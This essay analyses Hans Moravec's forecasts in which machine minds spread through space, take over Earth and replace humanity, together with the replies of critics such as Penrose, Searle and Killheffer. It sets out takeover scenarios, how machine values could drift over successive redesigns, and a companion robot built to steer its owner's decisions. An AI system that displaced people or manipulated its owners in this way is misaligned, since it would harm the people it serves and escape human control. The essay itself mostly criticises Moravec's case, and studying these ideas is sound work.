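Moravec was then writing a book called *The Age of Mind*, and Blair printed an extract from the draft with his interview. In it, a bubble of cyberspace expands as fast as any warning could travel. It swallows old Voyager probes, early Exes in their starships and "entire alien biospheres". The extract ends without describing what happens to Earth. In February 1995 Moravec used the same passage in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* and followed it with a paragraph about Earth, which lies at the centre of the expansion and "can hardly escape". The robots defending Earth are helpless because the bubble takes over the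 matter in their bodies. He added that they might carry on as simulations, defending a simulated Earth of simulated humans.

The version he gave Platt that year has no such wave. Machines in space use up the local materials and sunlight, outgrow the machines on Earth and are eventually tempted to use the planet as well. Moravec did not think humanity would last long, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless" because people would not know what had hit them. Elon University lists this remark in a collection of predictions, directly after his description of a warmly glowing region of space. The entry omits Platt's sentence about the machines wanting the planet, so humanity seems to die out because it is near cyberspace, whereas in the interview the machines take over Earth.

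In *The Senses Have no Future* (1997), Moravec repeated the paragraph about Earth, with robots in place of Exes, but dropped the pension. Before the expansion reached Earth, biological humans could only become robots or "retire into obscurity".

In *Robot*, Moravec returned to the idea of a comfortable retirement for people. The warning that Fehlinger quoted about the Ex ecology comes from the section "Coddling Earth", where Moravec wrote that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever". In his synopsis of the book, he described a gentler end, in which people enjoy their retirement "before we fade away".

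| Text | What comes to Earth | What becomes of the people |
|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Robots*, 1993 | Possible threats from space, which Earth's companies resist | They stay retired |
| Draft extract printed with Blair's interview | The extract ends before Earth's turn | The extract mentions only other life, which may continue as simulations |
| *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, 1995 | A wave of cyberspace | Perhaps they continue as simulations |
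| Interview with Platt, 1995 | Machines that want the planet | They soon disappear, but machines can re-create them |
| *The Senses Have no Future*, 1997 | A wave of cyberspace | Perhaps they continue as simulations |
| *Robot*, "Coddling Earth" | Something from the Ex ecology | Their comfortable life ends |
| Synopsis of *Robot* | No attack | They fade away |

Earth could resist some of these endings better than others. If a single Ex wants the planet, Earth's companies might fight it, pay it or find another Ex with a reason to stop it. The wave is made up of minds, and they could decide to go around Earth. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass and catches less than half a billionth of its light, so they would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. They would also have to let its sunlight through, or Earth would freeze.

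Moravec's reason to expect that Earth would not be spared must be competition. Even if nearly every mind in the region were content to leave Earth alone, a single mind that wasn't could take it unless the others were willing to stop it, a possibility he did not discuss.

### How much warning Earth would get

If a front starts at distance D and moves at speed v, its first light arrives after D ÷ c and the front itself after D ÷ v. The warning time is the difference. For a front that starts 1,000 light years away and moves at 99 per cent of the speed of light:

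1,000 ÷ 0.99 − 1,000 ≈ 10 years

Astronomers on Earth would see the front cross 1,000 light years in those ten years, apparently at about a hundred times the speed of light. This is an illusion caused by light from each later stage having a shorter distance to travel.

| Speed of the front | Warning from 1,000 light years away | Warning from 4 light hours away, about the distance of Neptune |
|---|---|---|
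| 0.5c | 1,000 years | 4 hours |
| 0.9c | 111 years | 27 minutes |
| 0.99c | 10 years | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.999c | 1 year | 14 seconds |

The last column is closer to Moravec's forecast, since his expansion begins in our own solar system. But people on Earth would have had decades to watch the Exes turn asteroids into machinery, so only the final step would surprise them. The distant aliens in his list, who had no part in building the machines, would have no real warning.

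Moravec did not calculate whether a region could spread so fast. He pointed out that minds inside cyberspace can travel as signals, at the speed of light. But a signal needs a receiver, so a physical object must first reach any untouched part of space. Building new probes also slows the expansion. If each probe covers 10 light years at 0.99c and then spends ten years building the next, the expansion averages only about half the speed of light. If it began 1,000 light years away, Earth would get roughly a thousand years' warning.

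In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies without stops along the way. They assumed that it could take Mercury apart, use the material to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, and launch small self-copying probes straight at their targets. They calculated that the launches would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours. The probes could reach roughly 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion at 0.99c, and the expansion of space would carry the rest out of range. Nobody has built a self-copying probe or a launcher capable of those speeds, so these figures are estimates of what physics allows if the engineering works. The probes would also fly past most of the matter on their way, whereas Moravec's wave converts everything as it goes.

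If machine minds can spread through space in this way, those of other civilisations may have started already. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and three colleagues assumed that some civilisations expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. This would explain why humans have appeared so early in the history of the universe, since later there would be no unoccupied space in which to arise. They estimated that such civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

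They estimate the speed from the fact that we see no such regions. If we ignore the expansion of space, a front moving at half the speed of light has covered only an eighth of the volume that its light has reached, so it has yet to arrive at most of the places where it is visible. At 0.99c it has covered 97 per cent. Almost everyone who could see a very fast region is therefore already inside it, so an empty sky is only weak evidence that none exist. The argument depends on converted space looking different from ordinary space, as it would if Moravec was right that it glows.

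### Living on as a simulation

Moravec argued in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* that cyberspace can memorise the old universe while consuming it, because cyberspace has far more room than the matter it replaces. The creatures it absorbs may go on living and growing without noticing any change. He thought they would even be safer than before, because they would have become valued parts of powerful minds.

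That safety lasts only as long as the minds value them. Moravec wrote that the region would re-create "everything of interest it encounters", so what survives depends on what interests the minds. They would have to choose what to keep, because an atom-by-atom record of everything the region consumed would not fit. Recording where a single atom is takes many bits, and at Moravec's cautious density, each bit takes 100 atoms to store. The people on Earth would need only a tiny share of that storage. Moravec told Platt that the machines could use data compression to leave out whatever "isn't important".

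Life as a valued part of another mind also has drawbacks. The owner can pause a simulated person, edit them or make them relive the same week a thousand times. Moravec expected human lives to recur in faithful versions, in artistic variations and as fiction. Under pattern identity, a faithful copy of an absorbed person is the same person, at least at first, so that person would suffer if the owner chose to make their life a tragedy.

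Moravec extended the same hope to people who had died long before the region arrived. Minds "somewhere intermediate between Sherlock Holmes and God" would study clues across the solar system and work out the past in microscopic detail. He described this to Platt as tracing atomic events backward in time.

Reconstructing the dead would be much harder than recording the living, because many of the clues have left Earth. Light that left in 1900 is now more than 120 light years away, and a region that expands more slowly than light can never catch it. If a person is a pattern, bringing someone back requires that person's own pattern. Many different pasts would fit the clues that remain. The minds could simulate one or all of them, but a simulated woman who fits the surviving evidence about somebody's great-grandmother may not have the great-grandmother's thoughts.

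### Whether it has already happened

Moravec closed *Pigs in Cyberspace* in 1992 by suggesting that if later minds replay human history often enough, we may be in one of the replays. He compared the cyberspace minds' interest in us to our interest in bacteria. People rarely think about bacteria, but occasionally someone looks at a particular one through a microscope. A powerful enough mind that recalled a human event in full detail would re-create the people in it, and they would be as alive there as anywhere. Even if such minds devoted only a tiny fraction of their energy to the human past, they would replay all of it many times.

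The arithmetic supports him on the cost. Suppose that about 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each, and that a brain needs a hundred trillion instructions a second, as he estimated in 1998:

10¹¹ people × (1.6 × 10⁹) seconds × 10¹⁴ instructions a second ≈ 1.6 × 10³⁴ instructions

If each instruction erased only one bit, a millionth of the Sun's light could power about 10⁴¹ instructions a second, enough to replay the lifetime activity of every human brain in history several million times a second. Even if simulating bodies and surroundings as well took a thousand times as much computation, thousands of replays a second would still be possible.

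Moravec's argument compares the number of replays with the original history, which happens at most once. If there are 999 replays, and nobody inside can tell a replay from the original, only one in a thousand of the people who seem to be living this moment is living it for the first time. He told Platt that the chance of things being as they seem was "essentially negligible". Platt inferred that, on this view, the human race is almost certainly extinct already, because the wave would have reached the original Earth long ago.

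Most philosophers know the argument from Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). In a comment that Boing Boing published as *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation* (2007), Platt pointed out that Moravec had proposed "exactly the same concept" in the 1990s, though he did not accuse Bostrom of taking it. The counting is the same, and both men assumed that a computer can host a conscious mind. They differ over what else they took for granted. Bostrom wrote the share of people like us who are simulated as:

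share simulated = (p × i × N) ÷ (p × i × N + 1)

Here p is the fraction of civilisations at our stage that go on to gain enough computing power, i is the fraction of those that choose to simulate their ancestors, and N is the average number of histories each of these runs. If one civilisation in a thousand gains the computing power, one in a thousand of those chooses to simulate its ancestors, and each of these runs a billion histories, then p × i × N is 1,000 and 99.9 per cent of people like us are simulated. The share stays small only if p or i is extremely close to zero. Bostrom therefore concluded that one of three things is true, though he did not claim to know which: almost no civilisation gains the computing power, almost none of those that do chooses to simulate its ancestors, or we are almost certainly simulated.

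Moravec ruled out the first two with his own forecast, in which machines reach that stage and take an occasional interest in us. His conclusion can then be no more certain than the forecast. In the same interview he rated his projection of the future as "at least 50 percent probable". If it has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, there may be a 50 per cent chance that nobody replays human history and that we are the originals, which is far from negligible. He could avoid this only by arguing that other civilisations would simulate us anyway, or that our existence is evidence for theories in which more people like us exist.

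In 1992 Moravec went further and wrote that the present moment is probably "a complete fabrication that never happened physically". This undermines his reasoning. He expected powerful machines because he had charted the progress of computers in this world. If somebody made this world up, they also made up the progress he charted, so it is weak evidence about the world outside. Bostrom avoided most of this problem by considering simulations of the simulators' own ancestors, whose world resembles the real one.

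Moravec saw no practical consequence either way. For someone in a simulation, the simulation is reality, and they have to live by its rules.

### Mind Fire

The last chapter of *Robot* goes beyond saying that our world may be a simulation. Moravec (1999), in *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, summarised the chapter for a mailing list whose members had reached a similar position by another path. He concluded that every possible world with observers in it is as real as ours. Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, gave a fuller version, under a title he had already used for a 1996 article in the magazine *Telepolis*. But he was not satisfied with the chapter. In *Existence as Ascription* (Moravec, 1999) he explained that he had wanted to rewrite it but had lacked the energy before publication, and he started again from two premises:

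- A properly designed mind in a computer can have conscious experiences, just as a mind in a brain can.
- Experiences of a rich virtual world can be as vivid as experiences of the physical one.

A human or an AI can live in either the physical world or a virtual one, which makes four kinds of life. Moravec was most interested in the AI in a virtual world, because one computer can hold both the mind and everything it perceives. The mind experiences a life there, though from outside the computer is a device that steps through a series of states.

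The same stored numbers can stand for text, temperatures or moods, depending on who interprets them and why. Moravec imagined an experimenter who builds a translating box so that he can talk to an AI inside a computer. He dies on his way home, and the box is destroyed. The computer keeps running, and nobody suspects that anyone is inside. Years later someone finds his notes and builds a new box, and the AI tells a long story about its life in the meantime. Moravec thought it obvious that the AI had existed all along, because it had been observing itself and so did not need an outside interpreter.

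Moravec then asked how far the machine's states could differ from the world they represent. The inhabitants of that world cannot tell how it is represented, any more than the creatures in the Game of Life can. An outside viewer needs a way to translate the states into a picture. Usually a short program does this, but a huge table that lists the right picture for every state would also work. Mathematically, such a table exists for anything that changes, so with the right one, the ticks of a clock are a simulation of the Roman Empire, and the jostling atoms in a rock are a thinking mind.

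Hilary Putnam and John Searle had objected that if any object can count as running any program, running a program cannot be what makes something a mind. Searle had also imagined a man who holds a conversation in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. In a 1999 letter about Searle's review of a book by Ray Kurzweil, Moravec blamed the dispute on old philosophical intuitions that clash with the new sciences of mind.

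Moravec accepted that any object can be interpreted as any computation, and still held that programs can be minds. He wrote "Which is fine by me" about allowing every interpretation that contains a self-aware observer. In his view, the minds in rocks make complete sense to themselves and see us as noise. He also noticed that the clock is unnecessary, because someone with the table can read the story directly from it. He concluded that a world doesn't need a machine, or anything else physical, to be real. It exists in the way Plato thought numbers exist, and our universe is the abstract world that happens to contain us.

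The weak step in Moravec's argument is the one from short programs to giant tables. He argued that there is "no obvious cutoff point" between a practical translation and an impractical one. That is true, but the two still differ, just as hills and mountains do without an obvious cutoff. A short program can display a simulated century of weather as easily as a simulated day because the simulation supplies the events. A table that translates a rock's states needs a new entry for every moment, and whoever writes the entry must already know what happens then, so the rock contributes nothing. Moravec concluded that a world needs no rock, but one can also conclude that the rock was never simulating anything.

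In the 1990s, David Chalmers added the test that a system running a program must also be disposed to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. An ordinary rock fails this test. Moravec answered that kind of objection by saying that a script can include a reply to every possible input, like a textbook that sends the reader to a different page for each answer. Such a script would pass the test, but the replies would again come from the script rather than the rock.

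### Why the world looks orderly

If all possible worlds are real, most of them are chaotic, so Moravec had to explain why ours has dependable laws. He compared the collection of worlds to a library of every possible book. Finding a particular book means choosing it letter by letter, which is as much work as writing it, so the library as a whole contains no information. Even so, some of the books contain characters who understand their own story.

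Moravec argued that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest world that can produce us, just as people come across the number 5 more often than 53,783,425,456. A universe with a few fixed laws and a long evolutionary history is simpler than one in which trillions of cells work together by coincidence. The same laws will probably hold tomorrow, because that is the simplest way for our minds to continue.

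At this stage, physical law "loses its primacy", as Moravec put it in his synopsis. If the laws are stable only because our bodies depend on them, then minds with adjustable bodies might escape them. He imagined someone who moves into a body with a knob that adapts it to a slightly higher speed of light. She turns the knob. If she still exists afterwards, she must be in a universe with the higher speed, since her body works in no other. Her friends at home see only a "suicide by tuning knob". Moravec thought such crude attempts would usually fail, but that minds in control of large regions of the universe might learn to control where they end up.

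On this account, death is an unplanned trip of the same kind, into another possible world. Consciousness continues in some possible worlds, and we only ever find ourselves in those. The next one might be a world in which superintelligent successors have reconstructed us. This idea offers some comfort to people in the path of the expanding region, but no more than it offers to any murder victim, and it does nothing for those left behind.

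Moravec also drew on the cosmologists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who expected intelligence to fill the universe and then survive its collapse. As the universe shrank and heated up, a mind encoded in its radiation could think faster and faster. If it did at least as much thinking each time the remaining time halved as it had during the previous halving, it would have infinitely many thoughts before the end, which Tipler called the Omega Point. On their theory, the final mind remembers and appreciates every moment of the past, and this makes our universe real rather than merely possible. Dewdney presented the Omega Point as the logical outcome of Moravec's last chapter. But it requires a universe that eventually collapses, and in 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up.

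### Is there still a reason to convert matter?

In his early essays, Moravec presented the spread of civilisation as the conversion of lifeless matter into mind. Mind Fire makes it hard to see what this would achieve, because if every possible mind already exists, building a computer to run one does not create it. In the 1998 essay, Moravec wrote that the suffering of simulated people "preexists", and that authors "merely look on". Their happiness must then preexist too. And if a rock already contains every mind under some interpretation, it is not lifeless before the conversion.

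The forecast can survive this. Exes convert matter because their neighbours do, and those neighbours may consume an Ex that stops to reflect on Plato. Moravec also held that choices matter to whoever makes them, because each of us follows only one path through the possible worlds and has to live in the world we choose. An Ex that wants more memory, or wants to meet other minds rather than just know they exist somewhere, still needs matter. These are reasons for a particular mind to want computing power, but not for anyone else to be pleased when it succeeds.

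Moravec could have restored the wider reason by saying that some minds count more than others. He already accepted part of this idea, since he thought we are more likely to find ourselves in simple worlds than in complicated ones. If running a mind on real hardware made it count more, filling a galaxy with computers would do some good. But the possible worlds would then no longer count equally, and the minds in rocks would count for almost nothing.

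Moravec also needed a weighting like this for the simulation argument, because counting replays means little if every replay exists whether or not anyone runs it. In his summary for the mailing list, he used simplicity to place us in "the boring physical universe that made us by Darwinian selection". That is hard to reconcile with his 1992 claim that the present moment is most likely a fabrication. The appeal to simplicity does not rule out a faithful replay, which would run inside an equally simple universe, but he gave no rule for weighing a replay against the original.

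## Why Moravec thought this was good, and what his first critics answered

Moravec's chapter "Mind Fire" gives little reason to be pleased that machines will fill the universe, but he had welcomed them on other grounds long before he wrote it. In his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that the machines would push people out of essential roles and "could displace us from existence". He was "not as alarmed as many" because he considered the machines humanity's progeny. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

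Moravec's reasons for thinking this future would be good are scattered across the 1988 book, the synopsis and his 1995 conversation with Platt, and some of them conflict.

Early readers disagreed about Moravec. Holt (1998), reviewing *Robot* for Lingua Franca in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, recalled that the Washington Post had called *Mind Children* "the most lurid book ever published by Harvard University Press". Platt quoted a reviewer, Poovan Murugesan, who complained of "irresponsible optimism", and Vinge, who said as praise that Moravec put other technological optimists to shame. Moravec's web page for *Robot* lists eighteen reviews, including ones in Nature and Red Herring. Arthur C. Clarke admired the "controlled imagination" of *Robot*, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Hans Moravec*. Friendly readers also had reservations. Burch (1998), in *Moravec's "Robot"*, recommended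 the book to fellow transhumanists but had misgivings about its speculative last third. McCarthy, in his earlier *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, wanted the first book to be franker about its wishful thinking.

### Children of the mind

The synopsis describes the machines as "mind children", or "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec told Platt that they would not mean our extinction, any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. As Platt understood the reasoning, future machines will develop from our programming as a child develops from its parents' DNA, and so should keep many of our priorities and values.

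The comparison with generations leaves out all the human children who would never be born if machines replaced humanity. Adults die whether or not they have children, so children take over a world that their parents were going to leave anyway.

Descent does not carry values by itself, either. A child ends up with values something like its parents' partly because it has the same kind of brain and body, and partly because people spend twenty years bringing it up. Moravec's answer, so far as he gave one, was that early robots would learn everything they knew from us and that their goals would be imitations of ours. That covers the robots people build. The Exes are many redesigns further on. Suppose that each redesign keeps 99 per cent of what the machine cared about before:

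- After 100 redesigns: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent remains
- After 500 redesigns: 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent remains

If each redesign kept 99.99 per cent of the machines' values, about 95 per cent would remain after 500 redesigns. Whether values are inherited therefore depends on how accurately the machines copy them, which we can't infer from calling the machines children.

There is reason to expect machines to pass on their values with high accuracy. A machine that cares about people has a reason to build a successor that also cares about them, since any other successor would neglect them. The constitutions that Moravec gave the Exes would also help. But selection among Exes would tend to wear away any concern for people, the value humanity would most want its heirs to keep.

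In *Matter Over Mind*, a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1990) was alarmed by Moravec's calm about this process of selection. He wrote that natural selection in biology has had billions of years of practice, and that he could hardly conceive of trusting an equivalent inside computers. Long practice is a weak reason to trust natural selection, since most of the species it produced are extinct. But Penrose had noticed a real gap, because Moravec offered no evidence that evolution among machines would preserve anything people care about.

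Moravec has since given up part of the argument. Gwern (2026) reports in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* that he agreed to an interview in April 2026, after almost two decades of public silence. In July, Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026) described a new interview in which Moravec, now 77, admitted he had wrongly expected advanced AI to consist of modules whose functions people would write. Modern neural networks instead learn their abilities from data, so people cannot fully determine what the machines are like. He still saw the replacement of humanity as a natural succession, not an evil, but he conceded that it could end in an Oedipal conflict, in which the child destroys the parent.

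Programming was to be the machines' DNA, but nobody is writing most of it. A network trained on an enormous amount of human writing probably takes in far more of human culture than hand-written modules ever could. Knowing what people value is different from valuing it, though, and a good confidence trickster knows his victims' values very well without sharing them.

Moravec's talk of robots as children also led critics to speculate about motives. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, told Bernhard Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* that he suspected "uterine envy" among the men who dominated the field. Platt had already asked Moravec whether robots made up for the children he could not have after treatment for cancer. Moravec said that his obsession with robots was much older than the illness. The argument about value inheritance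 is equally weak whoever was right about the motives.

### Hard to stop

Moravec considered intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms. He reasoned that each technical step imitates something that already exists in animals and brings its makers and users money, advantages over competitors and intellectual rewards. He told Platt that people like himself might have a little influence on this development, "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

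At most, this explains why something will happen. In an arms race, too, each side gains by taking the next step, but nobody concludes that arms races are good. Inevitability matters to what people should do, because it would be foolish to put everything into prevention if prevention were hopeless, but it doesn't make a bad outcome good.

Moravec's account of the incentives also fails at the final step. A firm that sells household robots benefits, and so do its customers, but the people whom the machines drive out of existence do not, and the firm's owner may be one of them. Competition may still push everybody past the point where they would like to stop, because anyone who stops alone falls behind. But people have sometimes managed to stop together. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although manufacturers profited from them.

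Moravec told Platt that reversing the evolution of technology would be a bigger disaster, because most of us would starve. This is a good argument against giving up farm machinery, but it doesn't apply to a society that keeps its machinery and declines to build minds it cannot control.

Moravec also did not consistently treat the future as fixed. He urged people to give the machines every advantage, which would have been unnecessary if people were bound to do so anyway. He also thought everything depended on how people designed the machines and their laws.

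Killheffer (1999), who reviewed *Robot* for Fantasy & Science Fiction together with a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, complained that neither author answered the question "Why would we ever choose a future like this?" He was not opposed to AI. He had cheered for Deep Blue against Kasparov and had argued for years with people who denied that machine minds were possible. But he wrote that people might choose not to build the robots, and that Moravec's own book might sow the mistrust. He also noticed that both authors assumed American capitalism would last forever, to the point that Moravec's superintelligences dealt with one another like corporations. This assumption matters because the argument that this future is inevitable depends on competition, and if societies can change how they compete, they can change what competition makes them do.

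### The next disaster

In his early essays Moravec had warned that some accident would eventually kill everyone if humanity stopped developing technology. He repeated the warning to Platt, listing climatic shifts, an unstable Sun, incurable diseases and comets, and said that "something big will come along that we cannot deal with." In a passage of *Mind Children* that Leithauser quoted, Moravec wrote that genes and ideas are often lost on "our small and fragile earth" when conditions change, and that they may be safer in data banks spreading through the universe.

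Over many millions of years he is surely right, but the natural risk over the next few centuries is small. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of around one in 10,000 per century, or about one in 3,000 over three centuries. Moravec thought his projection was at least 50 per cent probable, and in most versions of it biological humanity loses the Earth within a few centuries. Nobody should accept an even chance of disappearing to escape a one in 3,000 chance. Human-made disasters, such as nuclear war, are much more likely than comets, but he left them off the list he gave Platt, and it is far from obvious that more powerful technology makes them rarer.

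The exchange makes sense only if the machines count as us, so that humanity survives when they do. The disaster argument then depends on the claim about children and adds little of its own.

The argument from disaster also overlooks a less drastic solution in *The Age of Robots*, where the tame companies on Earth might defend the planet against threats from space. A company that can deflect a comet can do so while people still live here. The risk of disaster is a good reason to send something of Earth elsewhere and to keep copies of what we know, but it is no reason for the people who remain to give way to machines.

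### One robot at a time

Moravec insisted that nobody would impose any of this, and he thought people would want each new kind of robot. He told Platt that people would decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, and if they liked it, they could upgrade to one that learns. After that they could have one that claims to be conscious and has "nothing but your best interests at heart", and finally one that adds intelligence to the same pleasant personality.

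Platt asked about the rights of people who do not welcome this progress. Moravec, growing a little impatient, replied that they would get used to it and should enjoy the astronomical wealth. He may be right that they would get used to it, but people can get used to things they never agreed to.

A woman who buys a cleaning robot is not agreeing to a universe of Exes, and she can't agree to one for a neighbour who bought nothing or for children not yet born. On Moravec's own account, no customer ever buys an Ex, since a bankruptcy is enough to produce one.

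The order of the purchases creates a further problem. The last robot in the series will explain to its owner "why something that you want to do isn't what you should do", because it loves her. After that, a machine advises her on her decisions about machines. She may decide well, but her contentment is poor evidence that she chose freely, because the manufacturer designed the robot to make her content.

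Shortly before he described these free purchases, Moravec told Platt that progress, like evolution, "is inflicted on people." The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because the machines are not inevitable if people can refuse the upgrades, and the purchases are not really choices if they can't. The best answer is that each person chooses freely but the combined result is predictable, as with traffic. Any driver could take the bus, but there is still a jam every rush hour. Even then, people who chose to buy upgrades would not have chosen the combined result, just as drivers don't choose the jam.

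Platt also asked whether Moravec's work was as free of manipulation as he claimed. The draft of Moravec's next book, which he described as "a kind of speculative long-term business plan for humanity", referred to "Earth's small-minded biological natives".

### Kept in somebody else's memory

Moravec was also comforted because he expected the machines to re-create people in simulation. He told Platt that they would be interested in us as we are interested in the origins of life on Earth, and that they were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us.

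Penrose called the plan to recover the dead by running physics backwards "a total misconception". He wrote that no increase in computer power would make it possible, because nobody could know the present state of the world accurately enough. His objection does not apply to people whom the machines record before they die.

If pattern identity is true, a woman whom the machine minds record survives, in the sense that she wakes up and remembers her life. She once had a vote, a pension and the right to be left alone, but now she depends on what Moravec called "powerful patrons" in the draft that Blair printed. This may well be better than death, but it is very different from the future of a parent whose children have done well.

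Preserving people this way would also require very little affection for them. On Moravec's figures of 1992, storing everyone alive would take about 10³⁰ atoms, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the matter that the machines would forgo by sparing the planet. In *Robot*, as Killheffer quoted it, Moravec wrote that the machines will preserve us "in some form" even if their interests become "incompatible with old earth's continued existence". He took this prospect as a sign that the machines would value us. It is, but it shows almost nothing about how much, since they might care just enough to use 10³⁰ atoms on us.

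### The old soap opera

When Platt asked why anyone should want such a radical change, Moravec asked whether we really want more millennia of "the same old human soap opera". He saw life as "a set of stories" and thought people had already played out most of the interesting scenarios in human relationships. He argued that the universe is so big that its possibilities must exceed anything we can imagine, and he predicted "far more interesting stories".

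Anyone who thinks that a richer variety of thought and experience makes the universe better has a reason to welcome minds that think what we cannot. This argument is about what is good, unlike the argument that such minds are inevitable. It doesn't depend on the machines resembling us or on any human being surviving.

Variety is a reason to add machine minds, but Moravec used it to accept the loss of human ones. Losing them would reduce variety, and space has ample room for both. His own 1993 plan kept people on Earth and put Exes in space, which would have offered more variety than a future with Exes alone.

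Whether people have played out the interesting scenarios also depends on one's point of view. Someone who surveys all of history may find one courtship much like another, but the two people in it generally don't. Platt suspected that Moravec was simply a very intelligent man who was bored by the everyday world, and Moravec's remarks to others offer some support for this. He told Blair that as a child he was disappointed to find out that he wasn't a robot. Holt quoted him telling a reporter that he resented having "very insistent drives" that took great effort to satisfy and never went away. Holt compared him to the ancient followers of Orpheus, who believed that the soul belongs among the stars and that the body ties it to the earth. Moravec conceded to Platt that his endorphin levels might have been "misadjusted early on in life".

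### Would the machines be conscious?

If the machines feel nothing, nobody experiences the new stories, the simulated people are not really there, and our heirs are no more our children than a dishwasher is. Much of the early criticism therefore concerned consciousness. Penrose complained that Moravec treated the matter as settled, and he distinguished three positions that a reasonable person might hold:

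| Position | Could a computer do everything people do? | Would it be conscious? | What follows for Moravec's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking is computation ("strong AI") | Yes | Yes | Conscious machines overtake us |
| A computer can simulate the brain, but simulation does not produce consciousness | Yes | No | "Insentient robots" rule the planet |
| Consciousness uses physical processes that no computer can simulate | No | No | Computers stay subservient |

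Searle held the middle position, which makes Moravec's forecast turn out worst, because everything he predicted would happen on schedule but nobody would be left to experience it. Penrose held the last position. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that the statement is true, so she must be doing something other than following those rules. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows the rules are consistent. Nobody knows that about rules as complicated as those that might describe a human brain, and mathematicians make mistakes.

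Penrose also asked why, if computation produces consciousness, the parts of the brain that do most of the computing are not conscious. Moravec had estimated that the sensory and motor parts do perhaps a million times as much computing as the conscious part, so the amount of computing cannot be the explanation. Moravec would have had to appeal to the kind of computing, as he did in the account he gave Blair. In that account, a robot that has a model of itself, and applies to itself the psychology it uses to predict its owner, will conclude "I was afraid" or "I was loving". He thought a rich enough mixture of such models came "very close to human consciousness".

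Leithauser had objected to a step of this sort. In *Mind Children* Moravec proposed calling a robot's success signals "pleasure" and its danger signals "pain". After a few sentences he dropped the quotation marks and from then on wrote as though the words meant the same for robots as for people. Leithauser thought Moravec was probably entitled to this assumption but unwise to skip such an important controversy.

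Moravec later answered the philosophers at length. *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (Moravec, 1992) appeared in a collection for librarians. *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995) reviewed Penrose's next book, in which a human called Albert Imperator debates an advanced robot. The two men stayed on good terms and gave joint talks. In *Robots Rising*, an interview that Molloy (2001) passed on to a mailing list, Moravec said he had great respect for Penrose but thought he had grabbed "the wrong end of the stick" about AI. He advised sceptics to wait until they could argue their case with "wily conversational programs".

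Those programs now exist. According to Huxiu, neural networks could pass the Turing test sooner than Moravec expected. This counts against Penrose's position that computers would never achieve genuine understanding or intelligence. It doesn't help decide between the other two positions, because both predict the same conversational behavior.

The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed *Robot* for The New York Times and found its remarks on consciousness "bizarre, confused, incomprehensible" (quoted in the entry *Hans Moravec*). He considered Searle's Chinese Room a devastating argument against machine understanding. Moravec (1999) replied in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999* that the man in the room would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work, and billions of notes, to produce each second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would be in the changing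 pattern of symbols in those notes, and that it would not matter that the man lacked it.

If anything, Moravec's figure of 50,000 years was too low. At one step a second, that allows about 1.6 trillion steps, a sixtieth of what he thought a brain does in a second. The figure gives good reason to distrust intuitions about the room, because nobody can picture a process of that size. But it shows only that Searle's example fails to rule out understanding in the paper in the room. Moravec still had to say why the paper understands anything, and he relied on the way computer scientists interpret stored patterns. That leaves the interpreting to the computer scientists, and Searle's point was that such patterns need somebody to interpret them.

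Platt reported that Moravec also had a more practical reply, asking how anyone could prove that a robot isn't conscious if it says it is and seems to be. Probably nobody could. But Moravec also expected programmers to give the robot its pleasant manner and to build in what it says about itself, so its claim to be conscious would be weak evidence that it is.

In SIAM News, Case wrote that none of the formal arguments persuaded him as much as Kasparov's remarks after losing to Deep Blue. Kasparov had described the Deep Blue team in terms people usually reserve for a devious human opponent, and Case wondered when it becomes pointless to deny that computers think. He doubted the far future described in *Robot*, but thought Moravec's warning about the end of human work was reason enough to read the book.

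In *Robot*, Moravec collected the objections and answered them in the form that Alan Turing had used in 1950. Easton listed all nine, including that machines have no souls, do only what we program, will never be kind or original, and cannot have extrasensory perception. All nine are reasons to think that machines cannot think. Only one objection concerns the consequences of thinking machines, and it is that these would be too dreadful for such machines to be possible. That is easy to answer, because dreadful things are often possible. The list does not include the objection that thinking machines are possible and their consequences would be dreadful.

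### Objecting to replacement

Killheffer agreed with Moravec's arguments in principle but still felt strongly resistant to a future in which people would never settle Mars or reach the stars. He wondered whether this was nostalgia for a future that had never been likely, but in the end he leaned towards thinking that "no species should accept extinction without a fight".

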